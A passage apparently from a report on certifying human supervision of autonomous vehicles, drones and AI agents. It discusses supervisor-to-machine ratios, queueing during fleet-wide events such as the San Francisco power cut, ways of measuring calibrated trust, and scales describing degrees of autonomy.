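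A ratio of one to 100 counts only the commander, who gave the orders. Other people changed batteries, watched for hazards, ran the software that passed on the orders, and walked through the launch area to revive neutralised drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, another account from the same programme, divides the human team into five roles: a commander who set objectives, a separate operator at the controls, a "swarm health engineer", an operations officer and field support staff.

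Adams and colleagues say that the commanders completed their missions successfully, but they don't report a mission score alongside the workload figures. Success seems to have meant deploying the swarm, keeping it working and making progress toward the objectives. On the visitors' day, the stated aim was to launch every working vehicle and keep activity high. A certifier would also want to know how many tags the swarm missed, how many vehicles waited for orders, and whether a smaller swarm would have done better.

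### Staffing a fleet of driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person to 43 vehicles. If only 2,000 of those vehicles were on the road at a given time, the ratio would be about one to 29. Each car drives itself and sends the staff a request for advice when it meets something unusual, whereas the OFFSET commander directed the swarm.

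Few companies publish their ratio of machines to human supervisors. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to a Senate inquiry, describes the driverless-truck company's shifts and training but gives no ratio. May Mobility, Motional and Nuro also gave no ratio in their replies.

Whether one person for every 43 cars is enough depends on how often the cars need help and how long each request takes to handle. The demand figures in this example are invented. If each of 3,000 cars makes one request an hour and each request takes one minute, the work keeps 50 people busy, so with 70 on duty, 20 are free on average. At 1.5 requests an hour, the work would need 75 people. The 70 on duty can handle only 4,200 of the 4,500 requests each hour, so the backlog grows by 300 an hour. A new request waits more than four minutes after one hour and nearly 13 minutes after three.

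Fan-out gives the same result. One person can supervise 60 cars if each needs one minute of attention in every 60, but only 40 if each needs one minute in every 40. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per person falls between the two. With these invented figures, a 50% rise in the request rate would take a supervisor with 43 cars from having spare time to falling further and further behind.

Request rates change as companies alter their software. Motional said in its reply to the same inquiry that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. A ratio justified by last year's requests may therefore be too strict or too lax for this year's cars.

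Delays also depend on whether the staff share the work. Suppose requests arrive at random, still at one per vehicle per hour, and take one minute on average. If each of the 70 people had their own 43 cars, standard queueing theory predicts that 71% of requests would wait, and that the average delay over all requests would be about 2.5 minutes. If any of the 70 could answer any car, only about one request in 200 would wait. A certificate that stated only "one to 43" would cover both arrangements, despite the difference in delays.

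Sharing staff works because the cars usually need help at different times. Suppose 700 cars all ask for help in the same minute, on top of the usual 50 requests a minute. The last of the 700 waits about 10 minutes, and the staff need 35 minutes to clear the backlog because ordinary requests keep arriving. The hour's work would occupy only 62 people on average, so a staffing plan based on hourly averages would show eight to spare.

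### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, affecting nearly a third of the city according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. The requests came in a burst, a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the existing congestion. Waymo then paused the service and had its cars pull over and park.

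Waymo does not state how many requests arrived or how long the cars waited, so nobody can calculate from its account how many staff would have been enough. The 7,000 crossings aren't a count of requests, because the cars requested confirmation at only some of them. The account does establish that a precaution that made each car safer on its own overloaded the staff on whom all the cars relied. Waymo had added the confirmation step early on "out of an abundance of caution", when the fleet was smaller, and the step had worked in smaller outages.

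The power cut also undermined the other assumptions behind fan-out. Stanford CIS, the law school's internet and society centre, points out that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. The link to the remote staff may therefore have been weakest when the cars most needed it.

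The delays also affected people outside the cars. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports from a later city hearing that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders.

This shows the limits of an argument that remote assistance companies often make. Interiano writes that if nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This leaves it in a stable state, called a minimal risk condition, that protects the vehicle and those close to it. One truck on a hard shoulder is probably harmless, but hundreds of cars stopped in city traffic could delay ambulances that never come near them. A safety case for a fleet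 has to consider what happens when many vehicles enter this state at the same time.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Cummings, whose work on waiting time appears above, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Both criticisms concern the organisation and its staffing, which approving the vehicle alone would not cover.

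Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they query remote staff less often at dark junctions. In the formula, this lengthens neglect time. Waymo also announced new emergency procedures and more training for first responders, but not more remote staff. The change may well prevent a repeat of this event, but a flood, an earthquake or a faulty map could cause every car to send some other kind of query at once. A certifier could test for that by simulating an event that affects the whole fleet, with the usual number of staff on duty, and recording both the longest and the average wait.

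### Several people sharing many aircraft

Aviation researchers use "m:N" for arrangements where a small number of people, m, share control of a larger number of aircraft, N. NASA has studied such arrangements as a stage between one pilot per aircraft and fully autonomous flight. According to NASA slides, one small-drone delivery effort had goals of 1:4 at first and 4:400 in the long term. The slides also include a proposal to collect neglect and service times from Loon, a balloon operator. These would have provided real measurements for estimates like fan-out.

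Having four people share 400 drones (a ratio of 4:400) is better than giving one person 100, for the same reason that pooled staff are better for taxis. With the same random requests as in the taxi example, and people busy 71% of the time, a request waits 2.5 minutes on average for someone working alone, but about 24 seconds when four people share the work. Sharing requires a way to pass an aircraft from one person to another without losing track of who is supervising it, and neither figure includes the time spent on that.

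Most of NASA's evidence about one person supervising several aircraft comes from simulations. Aerospace America reports that researchers at NASA's Langley centre flew five drones at once, each with its own human supervisor, and afterwards used a simulator to have people monitor several aircraft at a time. The magazine's report on a later experiment cites a NASA finding that more than four aircraft could overwhelm one person.

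The later experiment gave each supervisor three aircraft. Wisk, a company developing pilotless air taxis, ran it with NASA at the agency's Ames centre. Wisk's staff monitored simulated flights between two airfields about 65 kilometres apart, and NASA supplied the air traffic controllers. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports that the researchers measured how quickly supervisors replied to messages, how long tasks were delayed, how well supervisors understood the situation, and how hard they felt they were working. These measures are more useful to a certifier than a count of aircraft, because they would show how a supervisor was failing to keep up. Wisk also hoped to convince the public and the industry that remotely supervised flights are practical, so an independent repeat would carry more weight.

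Four is unlikely to be a fixed limit. A NASA-published agenda for a working group on multi-aircraft operations includes an item on the "effects (or lack thereof)" of the number of aircraft on workload. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*, a contractor's report of a 2025 meeting, refers to research that attributes workload more to communication requirements than to the number of aircraft. The OFFSET figures are consistent with this, since the commanders struggled most with failing radios and picking vehicles by hand.

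A white paper from the working group, published by NASA, identifies voice contact with air traffic control as a possible barrier to routine m:N flying. Controllers expect a reply from the pilot of the aircraft they call. A person supervising three aircraft on different frequencies could receive three calls at once but can answer only one at a time. If several pilots share the aircraft, they must also agree on who answers for each aircraft. Handling more of these exchanges by data link might let each person supervise more aircraft without making the aircraft more autonomous.

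### US limits on drones per person

Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which contains the current US rules for small drones, limits a remote pilot to one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver (section 107.35). Operators also generally need permission to fly a drone beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. Companies that want one person to supervise several distant drones have therefore had to apply to the FAA individually.

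Part 108, a rule that the FAA proposed in 2025, would change this by letting qualified operators fly routinely beyond visual line of sight without a waiver for each case (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). The FAA sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and its contents were not yet public at the time (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). On 3 December, four days before the rule's legal deadline, the review was still under way (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

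*Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the proposal's permit for smaller, lower-risk operations and its certificate for larger or riskier ones, which come under closer FAA scrutiny. *New FAA Regulations*, by the training company Drone U, lists two key roles: an operations supervisor, who has final authority over the safety of the fleet, and a flight coordinator, who oversees flights as they happen. Neither summary mentions a maximum number of drones per coordinator.

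If the final rule also sets no maximum, the number of drones per supervisor will depend on what each operator can justify and what the FAA accepts. An operator that reported only its supervisors' average workload could make almost any ratio look safe. The FAA would learn more by asking how long a drone would go without a supervisor's response if a sudden storm forced the whole fleet to divert and land.

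## Why are scalability and trust measured in different ways?

A drone company can find out how many drones one person can supervise by running the same job with 5, 10 and 15 of them and recording how long each drone waits and how many mistakes the supervisor makes. It can't measure trust this way because trust is one supervisor's attitude toward one machine, and whether that attitude is right depends on how well the machine performs.

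A capacity test that ignores trust can be badly misleading. The delivery robots each need 2 minutes of attention after 10 minutes alone, which gives a fan-out of six. Suppose the supervisor spends half of those 2 minutes checking the robot's proposed route. If she comes to trust the robots completely and skips the check, interaction time falls to 1 minute and fan-out rises to eleven. She now appears almost twice as capable, but she is also more dangerous if some of the routes are wrong. The test will show this only if someone counts the wrong routes she lets through.

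### Why more trust is not always better

Scalability is a capacity of a whole arrangement of people, machines, software and procedures. If two arrangements are equally safe and cost the same, the one that can handle more machines is better.

Unlike higher scalability, higher trust is not always better. In *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, Kraus (2019) describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly with a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. A supervisor can therefore trust a system too much or too little, and the right amount of trust changes whenever the system gets better or worse.

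Official language sometimes obscures the difference between how much people trust a system and how much trust it deserves. The US Department of Defense's strategy for responsible AI includes "warfighter trust" among its tenets and aims to ensure it through training, testing and monitoring (Mezzacappa, 2025). A programme that took the phrase literally could succeed by persuading soldiers to trust a poor system. Testing guards against this because it can show how much trust the system deserves.

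Averages are also more useful for measuring scalability than trust. If one supervisor clears 20 requests an hour and another clears 40, the pair clears 60, and the average of 30 is useful for planning. If one supervisor trusts a cart far too much and the other far too little, their average trust rating may match the cart's performance even though both misuse it.

Trust is also hard to test twice. A company can repeat a capacity test with the same crew and expect a similar result, apart from some improvement with practice. But a supervisor who watches a machine fail during a trust test will remember the failure during the next one.

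### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. Other researchers define it as a willingness to depend on someone, or as the act of depending. Lee and See separate these definitions using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour.

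For example, a warehouse supervisor has seen a cart stop for every obstacle this week, so she believes it detects obstacles well. She feels confident in it, which is trust. She intends to leave it alone in the busy aisle, and actually doing so is reliance.

The sequence can break at any step. Lee and See point out that someone may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. People can also use a machine without trusting it. Hobbs and Li's *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that operators may rely on automation more when they have too much to do. If a busy supervisor accepts everything, a tester therefore cannot assume that she trusts the machine.

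Lee and See plot a person's trust in a machine against the machine's trustworthiness. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads to misuse, as when a ship's crew let a faulty navigation system take them off course for a day. Distrust lies below it and leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

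People from different disciplines often confuse the two axes. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* observes that an engineer may see "trust" as something to engineer, while a social scientist sees it as something between people. An engineer who promises to "build trust" into a cart will probably make it more reliable. That may be worth doing, but the supervisor's opinion of the cart may not change.

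Trust can also match a machine's average performance but be wrong in every condition. Suppose a camera system detects 95% of hazards in clear weather and 60% in fog, and half of the working hours are foggy. A supervisor who always expects it to detect about 78% is right about the average, but she checks too much on clear days and too little in fog. Lee and See would say that her trust has low temporal specificity, because it does not follow changes in what the machine can do. They call the ability to trust one function more than another functional specificity. The pilot in the go-around lacked this when she expected the co-pilot software to start the climb. Their third term, resolution, describes how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who rates an excellent machine barely higher than a mediocre one has poor resolution.

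Trust in a system can be fragile even when the system deserves it. The F-16 fighter has an automatic system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Hobbs and Li, it has saved 13 pilots since 2014. Yet in one study of pilots' trust, a pilot indicated that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers therefore gave doing no harm and not interfering priority over preventing collisions, and the system waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up. They accepted a later rescue to keep pilots from disabling the system, which seems a good tradeoff because it can't save anyone when it is off.

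### What questionnaires record

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and drew 12 statements from the groups, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers reverse the ratings for the statements that express distrust, then average all 12.

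For more than 20 years, researchers used the scale without testing it thoroughly. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two studies that did, each with 270 people in the United States. In one, participants read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that recommended phone plans, or a medical diagnosis app. The system performed well in half of the descriptions and badly in the other half. People who read about good performance reported much more trust, by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. The other study varied whether the system acted fairly and in the user's interest, and trust differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

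The trust scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system. After the researchers added the scores to a statistical model that already included age, gender, education, general attitudes and the version each person had read, the model explained more than 70% of the variation in these intentions.

This is good evidence that the scale detects large differences between described systems. But none of the participants used a system. They stated their intentions right after rating their trust, on another seven-point scale, so some of the match between the two may come from people wanting to answer consistently. A supervisor may also act differently in the fourth hour of a quiet night shift than she said she would.

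A single average can also hide mixed feelings. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but the 2025 analysis, like earlier ones, found two related factors. Suppose a supervisor gives the top rating to all seven trusting statements and all five distrustful ones, perhaps because the machine performs very well by day but alarms her at night. Once the distrust ratings are reversed, her average is 4.5, while a colleague with no opinion who answers 4 throughout averages 4. A certifier who saw only the averages would think they felt much the same.

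Twelve questions are too many to answer in the middle of a task, so researchers usually ask them at the end, when any doubt people felt during the work may have faded. The 2025 study produced a three-question version that also responded to changes in trustworthiness and predicted people's intentions. Shortening a scale without such checks is risky. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of a survey can easily undo its validation. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues also suggest, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, that the scale itself may bias people's answers. Such a bias would matter most to a regulator that set a pass mark.

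Porter and Fealing (2022) explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that until recently, researchers in US defence testing could judge operators' trust only by watching whether they relied on a system. Existing questionnaires tended to treat simple machines as though they had intentions, and were unpopular with operators. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) avoids this with nine questions, four about how well the person understands the system and five about how well it performs.

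Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested TOAST on military-affiliated and civilian groups. In both, the answers fell into the two expected factors, understanding and performance, and people's TOAST scores predicted their scores on related measures. Like the tests of the older scale, this shows that the answers fit together sensibly, but not that high scorers catch more of a machine's errors.

Asking about understanding separately makes TOAST more useful for certification, but it records only what people think they understand. The pilot in the go-around might have rated her own understanding at the top of the scale. An examiner could catch such a mistake by asking her what the software does after it announces a go-around and comparing her answer with the specification.

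A newer approach ties the questions to a particular task. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025, a different Lee from the 2004 review) reports a pilot test of a measure called responsivity. One of its scenarios is an unverified email that seems to come from the company's IT team. Scores were higher when the AI system was more responsive, and questions with a context were easier to interpret. However, some participants seem to have copied and pasted their answers, so the results are preliminary.

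Questionnaires about a person's general character are even less useful. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. An airline that used such a scale to reject complacent applicants might turn away the better monitors. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs more research.

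### Counting what people accept and reject

Behaviour seems a more solid measure of trust than opinion because a tester can count it, but the tester also has to record whether the machine was right.

Suppose an AI agent drafts 100 replies to customers who want refunds, and 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Ana and Ben each review all 100, and they score the same on a trust questionnaire. Ana accepts all 90 right replies and 9 of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 85 right replies and 2 wrong ones. Reviewers correct the wrong replies they catch, so those count as successes. A right reply that they reject counts as a failure, because the customer does not get the correct answer. A third reviewer, Cleo, accepts as many replies as Ben but chooses them almost at random.

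| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right replies accepted | 90 | 85 | 78 |
| Right replies rejected | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Wrong replies accepted | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong replies caught | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Acceptance rate | 99% | 87% | 87% |
| Successes out of 100 | 91 | 93 | 79 |

Ben's reliance is better calibrated than Ana's because he accepts 94% of the right replies and only 20% of the wrong ones, while Ana accepts nearly everything. The questionnaire does not detect this difference at all. The acceptance rate shows that Ana and Ben behave differently, but not who does better, and it cannot distinguish Ben from Cleo.

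Accepting 90% of the replies is not a sufficient target for reviewers, even though 90% are right. A reviewer who accepts 90 out of 100 replies could have chosen the 90 right ones, for a score of 100, or 80 right ones and all 10 wrong ones, for a score of 80.

Chen and colleagues list a better measure, positive predictive power, which is the share of a person's acts of reliance that were correct. It comes from an experiment in which 16 people searched aerial images with automated help, over 572 trials each. Ana's figure is 90 out of 99, or 91%, and Ben's is 85 out of 87, or 98%. However, a tester still needs all four counts, because a reviewer who accepted one right reply and rejected everything else would score 100% while wrongly rejecting 89 good replies.

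Which supervisor is better also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Ana makes 9 mistakes, all wrong replies that she lets through. Ben makes 7, rejecting 5 right replies and letting 2 wrong ones through. Ana is the better supervisor if rejecting a right reply does more than 1.4 times as much harm as letting a wrong one through. That is conceivable for refunds, where annoying customers with delays may hurt the company more than an occasional overpayment, but it would be very unusual for a drone that may fly into a building.

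These counts still do not isolate trust. Ana may have had too little time to read the replies, or Ben may know the refund policy better. A tester could check by giving Ana more time or testing her knowledge of the policy. If she still approves nearly everything, trust is a likelier explanation.

The method requires a lot of reading when errors are rare. If the agent made one error in every 1,000 replies, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 replies to see ten errors. Testers can plant extra errors, but if they plant many, the reviewer learns that the agent is unreliable and becomes more careful than she would be at work. Planting a few errors over several weeks of ordinary work would affect her trust less, but the test would take longer.

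### How approval changes as people gain experience

Most data on how people rely on AI agents come from the companies that sell those agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied users of Claude Code, a programming agent, who can approve its actions one at a time or let it proceed without asking. New users let it act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

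On its own, this could suggest steadily growing trust or growing carelessness, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. A company would conclude that oversight was collapsing if it tracked only approvals, or that users were losing confidence if it tracked only interruptions.

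The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, or how many bad actions went through while nobody was watching. People who liked the agent were more likely to reach 750 sessions, so part of the change may come from who kept using it rather than from what they learned. A certifier would need records of the same users over time, with an independent judgement of whether each action was right.

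### What signals from the body add

Sensors can record a supervisor's state without interrupting her. Damacharla and colleagues link heart rate, skin conductance, stress hormones and eye movements to stress, fatigue, attention and mental workload, but their table of measurements has no row for trust. Chen and colleagues describe skin conductance as a sign of emotional arousal or stress, though they also cite a review that covers heart-rate variability and brain activity as ways to measure trust.

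Trust is hard to infer from a signal such as pulse because the same signal can have many causes. A supervisor's pulse may rise because she doubts the machine, a storm is coming, or she has just run up the stairs. A calm pulse could mean that she trusts the machine for good reasons or that she has stopped paying attention.

Eye tracking is more useful because it can show whether a person looked at the information she needed. If Ana approved a reply without opening the customer's account, she cannot have checked the reply against it. But Damacharla and colleagues warn that the correlation between gaze and thinking is limited, so someone who did look may still have missed the problem. A certifier could count a missed error and then use the eye-tracking records to explain it.

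### Trust in many machines

The methods so far assume one person and one machine. A supervisor with twelve robots could in principle have twelve different levels of trust, or more if each robot has several functions. Whether people keep these levels separate affects how well a fleet works.

Keller and Rice tested whether people trust automated aids individually or as a group in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2010). Participants performed a simulated flying task while monitoring several gauges with the help of automated aids, some perfectly reliable and others not. They treated a perfect aid much as they treated the unreliable ones beside it. This gives certifiers good reason to check whether a single failure lowers trust in a whole fleet, but the study doesn't establish that it does, because its aids differed in reliability throughout the task.

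Shared trust of this kind can cause two opposite problems. Suppose eleven robots are right 95% of the time and a twelfth is right 60% of the time because of a damaged sensor. If the supervisor judges them all by the twelfth, she wastes time checking eleven reliable robots. If she judges them all by the fleet's average of 92%, she misses mistakes by the damaged robot that she could have caught. A questionnaire about her trust in "the system" would not reveal this second problem, because her opinion of the fleet as a whole would be accurate.

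Merging them is sometimes reasonable. If all twelve robots run the same software and one of them misreads a new type of barrier, the others will probably misread it too. But if one has a damaged sensor, she can learn little about the others from its failures. To distinguish these cases, she needs to know why the robot failed, which her screen may not show.

Supervisors of larger fleets also get less experience of each machine. A supervisor who has time to check 60 decisions in a shift sees 30 from each robot if she has two, but only five from each if she has twelve. A damaged robot that makes the wrong decision 30% of the time has about one chance in six of making five right ones in a row, so it may well look perfect to her. Its chance of making 30 right ones in a row is about one in 44,000. When staff share a fleet, each person gets even less experience of each machine. If 70 people share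 the requests from a fleet of taxis and each car needs help once an hour, any one person deals with a particular car about once in 70 working hours.

Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. As the fleet grows, she therefore relies more on her trust in each robot but has less evidence to base it on. Software that records and displays each robot's errors could supply some of the missing evidence, if someone or something detects those errors.

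People also learn from colleagues. Guo, Yang and Shi built a mathematical model of this, which they call trust inference and propagation. It treats a person's trust in a robot as a balance of good and bad evidence:

trust = good evidence/(good evidence + bad evidence)

When she sees the robot succeed, the model adds good evidence, and when she sees it fail, the model adds bad evidence. If a colleague trusts the robot more than she does, the model also adds good evidence, in proportion to the gap between their levels of trust and to how much she trusts the colleague. If he trusts it less, the model adds bad evidence in the same way.

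For example, suppose she starts with 5 units of each, so her trust is 0.5. If one success of her own adds 1 unit, her trust rises to 6/11, or 0.55. If instead a colleague whom she trusts at 0.9 rates the robot at 0.8, his opinion, with the same weight, adds 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.27 units, and her trust rises to 0.51. If she trusted him at only 0.2, her trust in the robot would hardly change. These numbers are invented, and the model estimates each person's weights from their ratings.

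Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model with 15 pairs of people who each worked with two drones, and it predicted trust better than a simpler model did. Two people and two drones are a small team, and the same equations may not hold for a control room of 70. Still, the basic idea matters for testing, because ten supervisors who talk to each other may give similar ratings after hearing the same story about one robot. A certifier who surveyed all ten would then learn much less than from ten independent opinions.

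### What two reviews of measures offer a certifier

Damacharla and colleagues collected more than 100 measures for human-machine teams and recommended ten. For people, they chose judgement, attention allocation, mental computation and human error. For machines, they chose errors, current state, and "robot attention demand", the share of time a machine needs a person. For the team, they chose productive time, cohesion and interventions.

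They considered trust important but left it out because they found no solid objective way to measure it. They did not apply this rule consistently. Cohesion is on the list, even though researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire and have no standard way to measure it in teams that include machines.

Elsewhere, the same review infers trust from fan-out and attention demand, and states that trust falls as demand rises. This is too simple. When the supervisor in the opening example skips the route check, each robot's demand drops from a sixth of her time to an eleventh, so by this rule her trust has risen. It has, but the figure does not show that the extra trust may be undeserved. And if a software fault made the robots stop twice as often, their demand would rise even if her opinion of them had not yet changed.

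Most of the team measures also favour speed. Productive time includes all the time a machine operates on its own, so a robot's drive to the wrong address counts as productive. Interventions are an exception. Damacharla and colleagues hypothesise, without data, that a team performs best with a moderate number of them, because too few leave errors in place and too many disrupt the work. This is the only measure on their list that, like trust, has a best value somewhere in the middle.

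Chen and colleagues keep trust in their survey and divide measures into human-centred, machine-centred and team-centred groups. They include surveys of trust, observations of how often people use an AI system's suggestions, and an index of suspicion, which makes their list more useful for studying calibration. One oddity is that they class positive predictive power as a machine measure, although a tester cannot calculate it without a person's decisions.

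Chen and colleagues rate machine measures as the most scalable, meaning that testers can easily apply them in many settings. The rating does not cover whether teams work well with more members, so it does not support an applicant's case for a larger fleet.

The survey also shows why trust and capacity should be pursued together. Chen and colleagues report that displays which explain a machine's status, reasoning and plans can improve trust, but may increase the person's workload and slow decisions. A company might add such a display after its supervisors report low trust, then find that they can no longer keep up with twelve robots. It would then have to simplify the display or reduce the fleet.

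Each of the three groups can still supply part of the evidence. Machine measures give the error rate for each function in each set of conditions, which is needed to judge whether trust is deserved. Questionnaires are a cheap way to find supervisors who trust the machine far more or less than its error rates justify, or a control room where trust has suddenly shifted. The people tested should resemble the eventual staff, because trust can differ between groups. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. Chen and colleagues found that most of the data behind such studies are unavailable or only partly available, so an applicant will usually have to collect its own.

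Team measures matter most for the supervision ratio, if the tester counts errors as well as time. Suppose the drone company plants ten wrong decisions in each of its trials. Supervisors catch eight with 5 drones, eight with 10 drones and three with 15, and no drone waits more than 20 seconds in any trial. Waiting time alone would suggest that one person can supervise 15 drones, but the caught errors support a limit of 10, at least until the company finds out why supervisors missed so many with 15.

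## What does a degree of autonomy say about a system?

Engineers usually give a machine's degree of autonomy as a level on a scale, but the many scales in use describe different things. On one scale for AI agents, a person supervises a level 3 agent and can undo its work, while on another, a level 3 agent acts by itself within set limits. A certifier who reads "level 3" has to find out which scale the applicant used and which facts about the team that scale omits.

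### Scales for decisions, cars, trains and medical equipment

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an influential ten-level scale describing how a person and a computer share a decision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of AI agents, traces the scale's origin to undersea teleoperation (the remote control of machines). At level 5 of the scale, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person stops it in time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it doesn't have to inform the person at all.

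A person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. In the go-around, the designers had designed the co-pilot software for level 5, but the pilot expected at least level 6.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The co-pilot software would rate high on the first three because it read the instruments, classified the approach as unstable and selected a go-around. It would rate low on the fourth because it waited for the pilot. A single rating for the whole system would not show which function failed.

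The usual scale for road vehicles is SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). At levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both while the driver watches the road. At levels 3 to 5, the system performs the complete driving task whenever it is on. The levels cover sustained driving but not brief interventions, so a car that brakes by itself to avoid a crash can still be at level 0.

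The rail industry's grades of automation run from 0 to 4 and depend mostly on which staff are aboard. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver in the cab starts it and deals with emergencies. Grade 3 trains, such as those on London's Docklands Light Railway, have an attendant aboard but no driver in the cab. Grade 4 trains, such as those on line 14 of the Paris Métro, need no staff aboard. The grade does not show how many of these trains each person in the control room supervises.

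Fisher and colleagues point to an International Electrotechnical Commission standard on medical equipment with "a degree of autonomy". It separates monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it, much as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens do. A drug pump might monitor a patient and calculate a new dose but leave a nurse to approve it. Aviation and shipping regulators have their own levels of autonomy.

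### Who acts, who monitors and who takes over

These scales overlap enough for a certifier to translate a level into four facts: who acts, who monitors, which person or system must act as the fallback when the machine fails or reaches its limits, and how long the fallback has to respond.

A vehicle's level of automation can change during a single journey. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) explains that one vehicle can have several features at different levels, and that its level at any moment depends on which are engaged. For example, a truck might have level 2, level 3 and level 4 features for motorway driving.

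| | Level 2 engaged | Level 3 engaged | Level 4 engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The truck steers and controls speed, and the driver does the rest | The truck | The truck |
| Who monitors | The driver | The truck | The truck |
| Who is the fallback | The driver | The driver, when the truck requests it | The truck |
| Time to respond | Almost none | However long the request allows | Nobody has to take over the driving |

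Suppose a truck is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, toward a lane closed by cones that its software cannot interpret. At level 2, the driver must notice the cones herself, and the truck covers 50 metres if she glances at her phone for two seconds. At level 3, she may be reading when the truck asks her to take over. If it recognises the problem 200 metres away, she has eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and steer. At level 4, the truck slows down and stops safely by itself, even if she is asleep.

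Fisher and colleagues describe the human's duty in similar terms in their own scale, which roughly follows SAE's. An operator must be prepared to intervene immediately under partial autonomy and on request under conditional autonomy, and may leave the system alone under high autonomy. None of these definitions includes a response time in seconds. A truck that gives 4 seconds' warning and one that gives 20 could both count as conditionally autonomous, although a certifier might accept only the second. The applicant has to supply the response time, with evidence that drivers can meet it.

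The 2021 edition of J3016 kept the six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). GlobalSpec reports that the new edition clarified how level 3 differs from level 4, including the role of the "fallback-ready user". This user may stop watching the road but must be able to take over.

A team operating at level 4 can still include people. The driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut operated at level 4, and their fallback was to stop, but they still depended on remote staff for advice at dark junctions. The level did not specify how many staff were on duty or how long a car might wait for an answer.

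### Why a wider scope can lower the level

Fisher and colleagues observe that widening a machine's scope (the range of functions it performs on its own) can lower its level of autonomy, because it may need help with the new functions. For example, a warehouse cart may need no supervision while it follows a marked aisle. If it also has to cross a yard where lorries reverse, someone may have to approve each crossing. The cart drives along the aisle as well as before, but the owner can no longer leave it alone for the whole shift.

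A robot with many functions can also need help often, even if each function rarely does. Suppose one robot has a single function, which needs human help in one hour out of 100. A second robot with ten such functions, which fail independently, would need help in about one hour out of ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%). A warehouse that left robots unattended only if they needed help in fewer than one hour out of 50 could leave the first robot unattended but not the second.

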